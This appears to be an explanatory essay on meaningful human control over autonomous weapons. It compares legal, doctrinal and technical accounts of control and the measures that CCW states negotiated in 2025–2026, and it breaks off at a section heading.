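# Designing Autonomous Weapons for Meaningful Human Control: Doctrine, Operations and Technical Measures

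## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Simple versions existed by 1907, when states agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what limits to put on more capable ones, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

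Much of that argument is about meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep enough understanding, influence and responsibility over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, still uses the phrase. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urges states to act now to preserve such control. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reported similar appeals that week from the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV. The conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, the amount of control people keep depends on existing law and on what armed forces and weapon makers do before anyone launches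 a weapon.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon works in terms of sensors and a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon identifies a possible target when the readings match the profile, which might be the radar signature, speed and direction of a certain type of military vehicle. It selects a target when it singles out one match to attack, and engages the target when it applies force. The person who activated the weapon knows the profile and roughly where and for how long the weapon will operate, but not which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

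A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, and its profile is little more than pressure on a plate. The definition excludes a drone that steers itself but fires only at a target somebody has chosen, as well as software that recommends targets to a human planner.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast two official definitions of autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which no existing or foreseeable weapon is, and so postponed the whole problem indefinitely. The US Department of Defense called a weapon autonomous if it could select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. That definition covers weapons already in service, and the ICRC and the campaigning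 organisation Human Rights Watch adopted much the same wording. But it is broad enough to group defences against incoming rockets with munitions that search a battlefield for targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the worrying kind of autonomy, which seems sensible.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a human's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop* that a human in the loop takes a direct part in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human out of the loop is absent from it. For weapons, this means a person must approve each attack in the first case, can only stop an attack in the second, and can do neither in the third.

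The Reaper drone is flown remotely by a crew who may be very far from the aircraft. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons policy NGO Article 36, quotes the UK government's assurance to Parliament that Reaper is not autonomous and that every use of its weapons depends on a command from the flight crew.

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, usually has a person on the loop. It shoots down missiles in the last moments before they would hit the ship, when waiting for a person to approve each burst could take too long. The gun detects and engages the missile by itself while an operator watches, ready to cancel or suspend firing.

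Israel's Harpy is an example of an out-of-the-loop weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the radar. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, calls it "fully autonomous" and a fire-and-forget weapon. IAI also advertises that a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, a newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours without operator intervention after activation.

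These labels describe the person's position relative to the loop but give very little information about what the person can do there. An operator with two seconds to decide and a blurred image is still formally in the loop. Human Rights Watch made a related point in 2012 when it counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because human supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively out of the loop.

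Harpy is also not typical. The ICRC reports that militaries generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the notorious exception. The ICRC is concerned about the trend toward AI in targeting, swarms, a wider range of targets and more offensive loitering munitions.

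A hypothetical weapon of that last sort can help test ideas about control. Suppose an army builds a loitering munition to destroy air-defence vehicles, the trucks and tracked carriers that transport radars and anti-aircraft missiles. A unit launches it towards an area where such vehicles probably are. The munition flies a search pattern, compares its sensor data with a stored target profile, and attacks the first match. People decide to launch it and choose the area and the profile, but no one chooses the specific vehicle it attacks. The example leaves open whether an operator can watch the search, how long it lasts and how close a match has to be, because the designers and the commander decide those things.

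### The rules an attack has to meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. They can use machines for technical tasks, but they must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful.

Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An air-defence vehicle qualifies by its nature and will probably still qualify an hour later, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed qualifies only while they are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for such trucks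 could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

Soldiers who are *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, are protected from attack. The clearest case is a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands. The meaning of that gesture changes the soldier's legal status within seconds, but the ICRC points out that to a sensor the movement may look much like a soldier raising a weapon to fire.

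Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack on one of the vehicles that the invented munition is designed to attack may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded hospital, even though the vehicle matches the munition's target profile equally well in both places. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this possibility for Harpy, since an enemy can quickly drive a mobile radar from an uninhabited spot to the neighbourhood of a school or hospital. The military advantage can change too, as destroying an air-defence vehicle may matter a great deal just before an air raid and much less after it.

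Precautions in attack are the steps people must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm, giving warning where circumstances allow, and cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the air-defence vehicle, the attacker must do everything feasible to call off the attack. A safety feature alone does not fulfil the commander's duty. In the ICRC's view, if another available weapon would let a person intervene to prevent the harm, the law may require the commander to use that weapon instead.

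Timing makes autonomous weapons awkward under all of these rules. Someone using a rifle or a guided bomb assesses a particular target shortly before firing, whereas the last certain opportunity for judgement with the invented munition is at launch. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins. The ICRC places it at activation and concludes that the user must assess, in advance, every strike that could happen across the area and period of operation. This is realistic only if the area is small, the period short and the target profile narrow.

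### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into use with an April 2013 paper criticising British policy. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires on its own sensor data, and held that this could be entirely legal. The two positions were compatible because "human control" by itself requires very little, since a person always sets some parameters of the mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

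The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it and records that many states welcomed it at a CCW meeting in May 2014. Diplomats without technical training could use it, and it let them discuss what people should do without first agreeing on what autonomy is. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute its appeal partly to its "constructive ambiguity". But the ambiguity also let people mean different things by it. UNIDIR noted that speakers were already dropping "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon and others control over a strike. Rival accounts of the standard have multiplied since.

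People wanted human control partly for the legal reason given above, that the rules call for judgement in context and somebody has to be in a position to exercise it. A closely related reason is safety. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers induced image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human operator would catch at once. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that even if this came true on average, a machine could still, in a particular case, make a disastrous error that a person would have avoided.

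Accountability is a separate worry. A conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon would do may have neither. The programmers and the manufacturer can argue that they were even further removed from the event. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is overdone, because a conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where its use is permissible, and one who deploys it elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this assumes the commander can predict how the weapon will behave, which may be impossible in a crowded, fast-changing battle. Their reply is strong for weapons that conduct long searches over busy areas, but much weaker for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

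The argument from dignity holds that a decision to kill should come from someone capable of recognising the victim as a person. Burri also rejects this argument, comparing the machine to a lion, whose hunting nobody calls disrespectful. Better sensors weaken the argument from safety, but they will not persuade people who accept the argument from dignity. How much human control is needed therefore depends partly on the reason for wanting it. The case for human control does not depend on dignity, however, since the ICRC leaves ethics and accountability outside the scope of its 2026 paper and still derives strict limits from the law alone.

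### Doctrine, operations and technical design

*Editorial for the Special Issue on Meaningful Human Control and Autonomous Weapons* (Umbrello, 2022) summarises a paper by Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott, who hold that meeting the standard of meaningful human control will require doctrinal, operational and technical responses at the design stage.

Doctrine means standing rules that apply to every mission. For the invented munition, doctrine might say which rank can authorise a launch and what training the crew needs. Operational measures apply to a particular mission. They might limit the munition to one valley for forty minutes, after a reconnaissance flight has found no civilians there. Technical design covers what the hardware and software make possible, such as a video link, an abort command, a boundary that the munition cannot cross or a timer that disarms it.

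Doctrine, operations and technical measures have to be designed together, rather than having engineers build the weapon and officers work out the rules afterwards, because officers cannot order a control that the hardware and software do not support. An order to abort if civilians appear is useless unless the munition sends back a usable picture, leaves the operator enough time to respond and can receive the abort command. A forty-minute limit on the search requires a timer that ends it. Technical measures also depend on how the unit operates, since an abort button protects nobody if the unit has assigned no one to watch the screen.

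The 2012 US directive, quoted by UNIDIR, requires that autonomous weapons "shall be designed to allow" commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The ICRC wants designs that let the user monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. For weapons without those features, the ICRC wants an effective means of self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup that deactivates the weapon. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that designers may have to limit a system to human speed, and that decisions made earlier in the process cannot substitute for control during use.

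Human control is difficult to maintain when a weapon loses its radio link. Armed forces most want autonomy when an enemy is jamming communications or the weapon has flown out of range, but an abort command cannot reach the weapon in those conditions. In 2014, UNIDIR asked how anyone could exercise meaningful control in such cases, or check that a weapon beyond contact had stopped operating autonomously. For the invented munition, someone has to decide before launch whether it will keep searching, fly home or destroy itself if the link drops, because no order can reach it after that.

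## What makes human control meaningful

Deciding before launch what a munition will do if its radio link drops is a kind of human control, but people disagree about whether it is enough. Between 2015 and 2019, four pairs of authors listed what they thought meaningful control should require. Their lists overlap a good deal, but applying them to particular weapons reveals differences.

- A screen operator presses "fire" whenever the screen says so.
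- An anti-vehicle mine lies under a road until something heavy enough drives over it, perhaps the next morning and perhaps ten years later.
- The invented loitering munition searches one valley for air-defence vehicles for forty minutes. Its commander knows the target profile, has read the test results and has a fresh reconnaissance report showing no civilians in the valley. After launch, nobody watches the munition and nobody can call it back.

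The verdicts on the mine below are inferences from each pair's criteria, and so are most of those on the munition.

### What people must know, and when

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, develop the position of Article 36, which Moyes helped to run. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. From there they arrive at four key elements:

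- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon behaves as expected within known limits, fails gracefully when something breaks, and lets its operator find out which goals and constraints it is following.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use.
- Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. Someone starts the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and something can interrupt it later.
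- Accountability to a certain standard, which reaches the organisations that produce the weapon as well as the people who use it.

"Timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and it may come from another system or process instead of a person. A timer that disarms the munition might therefore count as timely intervention.

Roff and Moyes are much stricter about the unit of control, which they take to be the individual attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, puts the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack at the tactical level, where units fight. In their view, a general who approves a campaign plan has not controlled the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new order. They worry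 that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If an army could treat a week-long search of a province as one attack, a single decision at the start would satisfy the law. They concede, though, that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time the strikes in one attack may be.

The screen operator obviously fails this standard. The mine also fails, even though the device itself is about as predictable as a weapon can be, because nobody can predict what traffic will cross it. The soldier who laid it acted on information that soon goes out of date, and no one can intervene afterwards. The munition probably passes, since it carries out one attack in a small area using recent information. Its margin is thin, though, because a wider area, a longer search or a more complex environment would each weaken a commander's ability to predict the outcome, according to Roff and Moyes.

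In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre argue from weapons that armed forces already use. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. ICRAC's definition would rule out even the sling, so it does little to explain what is new about autonomy.

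They look instead at what existing practice has in common. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming weapons without a button press for each target. Horowitz and Scharre count both as controlled, unlike a person who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. They identify three components:

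- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Design, testing and training together ensure effective control over the weapon's use.

A weapon can be under meaningful human control even if no one can recall it. Fire-and-forget weapons qualify because a trained operator understands their limits and how they will behave in a given environment. No single person has to understand the whole operation. One person may choose the target and another may release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part.

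The munition meets this standard fairly comfortably. The mine could meet it if an engineer lays it across a track that only tanks use, for a battle expected that night. It would fail if it were still active three years later, because the engineer cannot have enough information about who will be using the track then.

The method's weakness is that it tends to approve whatever armies already do. Horowitz and Scharre say that a practical definition cannot rule out weapons now used "without controversy", which leaves open who decides what is controversial. They were also cautious about their result. At the Geneva meeting that April, CNAS (2015) said the components helped to explain how people control non-autonomous weapons, but took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

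### Levels of control

ICRAC's later work supports a less uniform standard. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for the group, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that one rule for every weapon will be too strict or too lax. A rule strict enough for a weapon searching for targets in a town would also ban the Phalanx gun. They find the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach too lax because it places control in mission planning, which may work for targets that planners can map in advance but works badly for those that appear during the mission.

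Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. A person has to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or cause them excessive harm. Human involvement also has to secure the legal conditions for assigning responsibility when the use of a weapon breaks the law. Finally, a moral agent, which a machine is not, has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. They then adapt a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and say where each level is acceptable.

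| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | For targets that people chose at the planning stage, or in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
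| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can veto | For purely defensive systems such as Phalanx |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no human role after activation | Never, unless limits of space and time are so tight that the choice of target is really the human's |

"If-then" rules set the level of human control for a weapon. The "if" part covers the mission (such as attacking a planned target or searching for new ones), the location (such as empty sea or a town) and how the weapon works. The "then" part states the level. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour are strong reasons for L1 or L2, because they make a weapon less predictable. States would have to agree on each exception internationally, and without agreement the default applies.

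An operator may fire several missiles at a particular column of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini class this as L1, though it looks like L5, because the operator chose the column. Britain's Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box", an area the operator designates, and hit what it finds there. The operator needs good reason to think the box contains targets, because Brimstone cannot loiter and would be wasted if it found none. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but do not make it an exception, because the missile picks the target.

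Brimstone's history also bears on Horowitz and Scharre's method, because the early version was already in service but too autonomous for its users, at least in the Afghanistan war. It worked only in its autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement there. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

If a Brimstone in a kill box fails, the munition does too, because it is an offensive weapon that loiters and looks for targets nobody has identified. Adding a video link and an abort button would not be enough, since that would only raise it to L4, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reserve for defence. To pass, the munition would have to send back what it found and let a person choose the target. The mine is an L5 weapon with a tiny area and no time limit. Calling it defensive does not help, because the defensive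 exception requires a supervisor and the mine has none.

The screen operator case is formally L3, because a person approves every attack. But Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude it through a separate requirement about the quality of human involvement: operators must be able to understand the machine's data and the reasons for its suggestions. The levels describe who holds which power, so they have to be read together with that requirement.

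### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, depending on the kind of control they have. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described one such kind in 1998 and called it guidance control. It depends on the "mechanism", the decision process that leads to the action, and has two conditions.

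The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it can recognise a strong reason to act or refrain, and act on it, in a fairly broad range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia does not meet this condition if they see someone in the street who needs rescue and know that helping is right, but cannot leave the house. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which requires them to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter remains responsible because they chose to rely on chance, whereas a victim of brainwashing did not choose how their decisions are made.

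Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven get from there to weapons in four steps.

1. They extend the mechanism beyond the head. If people think and act partly through tools, a commander who acts through a munition decides partly through it. The conditions then apply to the people, software and hardware together.
2. They sharpen "responsive to reasons" with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person who knows something holds a belief that follows the facts: they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Suppose a system reports whether children are present at a target. It must report children if there are any, and must not report them if there are none. A good record is not enough to establish this. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky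 in the snow a wolf.
3. They apply the same test to moral reasons. If the presence of children is a reason to stop, the system's behaviour has to change when children are present. This gives the tracking condition: a system must demonstrably and verifiably be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate the person from the effect.
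4. They turn ownership into tracing. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With a weapon, the trail may lead to a designer, a programmer or a commander. The tracing condition requires at least one such person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

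A single person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but nobody satisfies the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

Tracking and tracing are both necessary for meaningful control. Neither requires a decision close to the moment of attack, and on this point Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro. But they also deny that using NATO's existing targeting procedures correctly would be enough, since a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the machine.

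The munition satisfies tracing because the commander understands it and accepts responsibility. Whether it satisfies tracking depends on the valley. The munition cannot recognise a surrendering crew or a bus that has stopped beside its target, so it cannot respond to these reasons not to attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine, as when separate lanes keep automated cars away from cyclists. If the valley really stays free of civilians and nobody there tries to surrender, the munition may satisfy tracking despite its limits. They think current systems would fail to do so on an ordinary, changeable battlefield.

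Weight plays the same role for the mine as the snow did, because it correlates with tanks but buses are heavy too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway for advantage, has meaningful control, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons. It follows, strangely, that an army that mines a road to destroy all traffic, including buses, controls its mines and is guilty of the result, while an army that lays identical mines hoping that only tanks will come does not control them. Control in this sense makes blame fair but does not make an attack lawful, so a state that adopted the two conditions would still need the ordinary rules of war.

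The screen operator contributes nothing to meaningful human control, but the system may still be under such control. It may track the reasons of designers or policy-makers instead of the operator's, and someone else may satisfy the tracing condition. In practice, a system built around such an operator would usually fail these conditions. It is harder to decide which moral reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

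### Judgement or control

The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from its 2012 directive. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, explains why. Control concerns what a person can make a weapon do, while judgement is what the person brings to the decision to use force. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet approve its recommendations by reflex, with little or no judgement.

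Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. In the American view, a shell that senses a certain category of vehicle and steers itself towards one also carries out its crew's intentions and does not replace their decision.

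The paper also argues on legal grounds that human control should not be "an end in itself", though it may help to achieve the aims of existing treaties, which are distinction, proportionality and precautions. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because a gun firing at missiles and a weapon searching a city need different amounts of human involvement. The United States also expects technology to make any fixed standard obsolete soon after states agree on it. In 2024 it repeated that the legal question is how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

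The word "meaningful" was added to exclude operators who act by reflex, so such operators are a poor argument against requiring meaningful human control. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff examined how similar "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are in a December 2016 paper for delegates. Both phrases rule out the reflexive operator.

Judgement can be complete when the munition leaves the ground, but control in the everyday sense has to last as long as the weapon can still act. The commander in the example has judged carefully and then has no control for forty minutes. American policy allows for this. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon.

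The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the state using the weapon decides what is appropriate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, warns that flexible judgement can become nominal oversight when software produces more targets than people can examine. It also reports that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

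### Where the accounts part

| | Presses "fire" on cue | Anti-vehicle mine | Munition with informed commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails | Fails once the information is stale | Probably passes while area and time stay small |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails | Passes only for a brief, well-understood use | Passes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails, though formally at L3 | Fails | Fails |
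| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Usually fails, depending on the rest of the system | Fails, unless only military vehicles can reach it or the user means to hit anything | Passes if the valley stays free of people the munition should spare |
| United States (judgement) | Fails | Depends on the judgement behind laying it | Passes |

The example of the screen operator prompted the discussion but is of little use for choosing between the accounts. The munition example is much more useful. The disagreement is about whether its commander, who chooses a type of target and a place to look, has chosen a target. More information would not settle this, because the commander is already well informed. Horowitz and Scharre require only an informed decision to use the weapon, and Roff and Moyes require only an informed decision about one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to choose the specific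 thing the weapon will hit.

More recent restatements have not closed this gap. Human Rights Watch (2025) told states in an online consultation that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality depends on conditions that change quickly. It added that the value of limits set in advance depends on their quality, and that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it. It is unclear whether forty minutes counts as "long before". Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, by contrast, treats control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators, and suggests that the operator may have the least control of the three. On this view, a commander's limits on area and time can matter more than a last-minute chance to intervene.

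In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) define meaningful control as the combination of human understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility. They draw on the tracking and tracing account but reach a stricter conclusion about weapons. In high-risk operations, which they say include deploying autonomous weapons, AI may only support a human who makes the final decision, a requirement the munition would not meet.

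### Is the phrase too vague to design for?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to settle the problem but only moved the argument to the word "meaningful". The lack of a definition is a more serious problem for engineers than for diplomats. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that designers did not know which requirements followed from the principle. A team designing the munition for meaningful human control might add a disarming timer to satisfy Roff and Moyes, or a menu of targets to satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, and the two choices would produce different weapons.

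States have made the same complaint. Russia objected during the 2025 consultations that even the newer wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was subjective and open to different interpretations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Liu and Xu agree that there is still no universally accepted definition.

Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" only indicates that the necessary form of control still has to be specified, and that delegates who fixate on the adjective have missed the point. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* concedes that the requirement was "little more than an empty box" and proposes levels and rules to fill it. Meanwhile, governments kept talking because of the same ambiguity that had made the phrase popular.

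There is decent evidence that this worked, up to a point. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text drafted in Geneva. The ICRC (2026) notes that the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control now lists specific measures as practical guidance, so people can evidently specify what the phrase requires.

Defining meaningful human control more precisely has not won over the main opponents. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that both countries sought late changes and deletions to the draft, and that the US wanted something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty. A more precise definition would not remove that objection, because the US opposes any fixed threshold.

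Designers can improve human control before diplomats resolve this. Under every account, control is less meaningful when the operator merely presses a button on cue, and more meaningful when the munition searches a smaller area for a shorter time. The harder decision is whether to let a person select each target, because that requires a working link during the search and the accounts conflict on whether it is necessary.

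## What states have agreed that control requires

The governments negotiating in Geneva have agreed on a list of measures, most of which a state can take before launch. The list does not require a person to select each target. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which CCW states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), adopted the list by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. Any of the 128 states parties could have blocked it, so the list is a fair guide to how much control even reluctant governments will accept on paper.

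The list is a set of draft elements, not a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of talks.

### The measures in the December draft

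The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) starts from a general requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase does not specify when people must exercise control. Earlier that year, according to Reaching Critical Will, the Chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly and beforehand. The measures in the draft allow both kinds of control.

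For the invented loitering munition, the agreed measures would work roughly as follows. The commander limits the type of target (air-defence vehicles), the area (the valley), the duration (forty minutes) and the number of attacks the munition may carry out on its own. Engineers prevent the munition from significantly changing these settings by itself, for instance by learning in flight to accept looser matches. They also give it an abort command, a self-destruct or some other means of disarming itself. Before launch, the state reviews the munition's legality, tests it in realistic simulations and trains the crew in its limits. The crew should have an interface they can understand, and the state should take steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

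The draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a munition that nobody can call back could still comply if it had a self-destruct timer. Such a munition fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, so the draft's list is closer to the positions of Roff and Moyes, or of Horowitz and Scharre, than to theirs.

The adopted report omits several of these measures. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the Chair's draft of June 2026 with the adopted report, which the UN published on 14 September, and found that the group had removed many of the safeguards. The article did not list the measures marked "apparently kept" among the deletions.

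| Measure in the December draft | Kind | Fate by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Doctrine | Apparently kept |
| Legal review of new weapons | Doctrine | Kept |
| Further review after significant modifications | Doctrine | Dropped |
| Training and instructions for commanders and operators | Doctrine | Apparently kept |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Operations | Apparently kept, with disagreement over how binding they are |
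| Limit on the number of engagements | Operations | Dropped |
| Use only against "military objects" | Operations | Dropped before the final session |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | Technical design | Accounts conflict |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Technical design | Apparently kept |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Technical design | Apparently kept |
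| Understandable interfaces | Technical design | Apparently kept |
| Steps against automation bias | Doctrine and technical design | Apparently kept |

The limit on the number of engagements matters much less for a munition with one warhead than for a drone with six missiles, which could attack six times in the same valley within the same forty minutes. Roff and Moyes would call for a new human decision before each further attack. During the final session, the ICRC asked the group to restore this limit, saying it gave concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and was not redundant.

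Accounts conflict on whether the group deleted the clause on mission parameters. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions. But in a United Nations transcript from 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey explained how it understood paragraph 36(d) and described a clause about mission parameters. The group may have deleted the clause that evening, or kept a version that the magazine did not take into account. Turkey understood the paragraph to mean that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person has authorised. That seems compatible with the clause's purpose, which is to stop a weapon from widening its own mission.

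### Requirements or options

States also disagreed about how binding the remaining measures were. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" in the Chair's text for the final session risked making essential safeguards optional. Canada said it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances.

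The ICRC disagreed. It argued that every autonomous weapon requires all of the measures, although the details will vary, and that "can" means the user must be able to do the things listed. It added that the measures were already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or search time, and that they reflected what armed forces do with existing weapons. On Canada's reading, an army could restrict the munition to a small valley and decide that it needs no means of deactivation, whereas the ICRC would require both the restriction and a means of deactivation.

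The choice between "shall" and "should" also led the Chair to remove a paragraph on the manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The Chair said the subject might return in future negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

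Even "must" is weaker than it looks, because Turkey accepted the word on the understanding that it only restates the duties each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so in its view the paragraph on legal reviews does not extend that treaty's review obligation to Turkey.

### Control and human judgement

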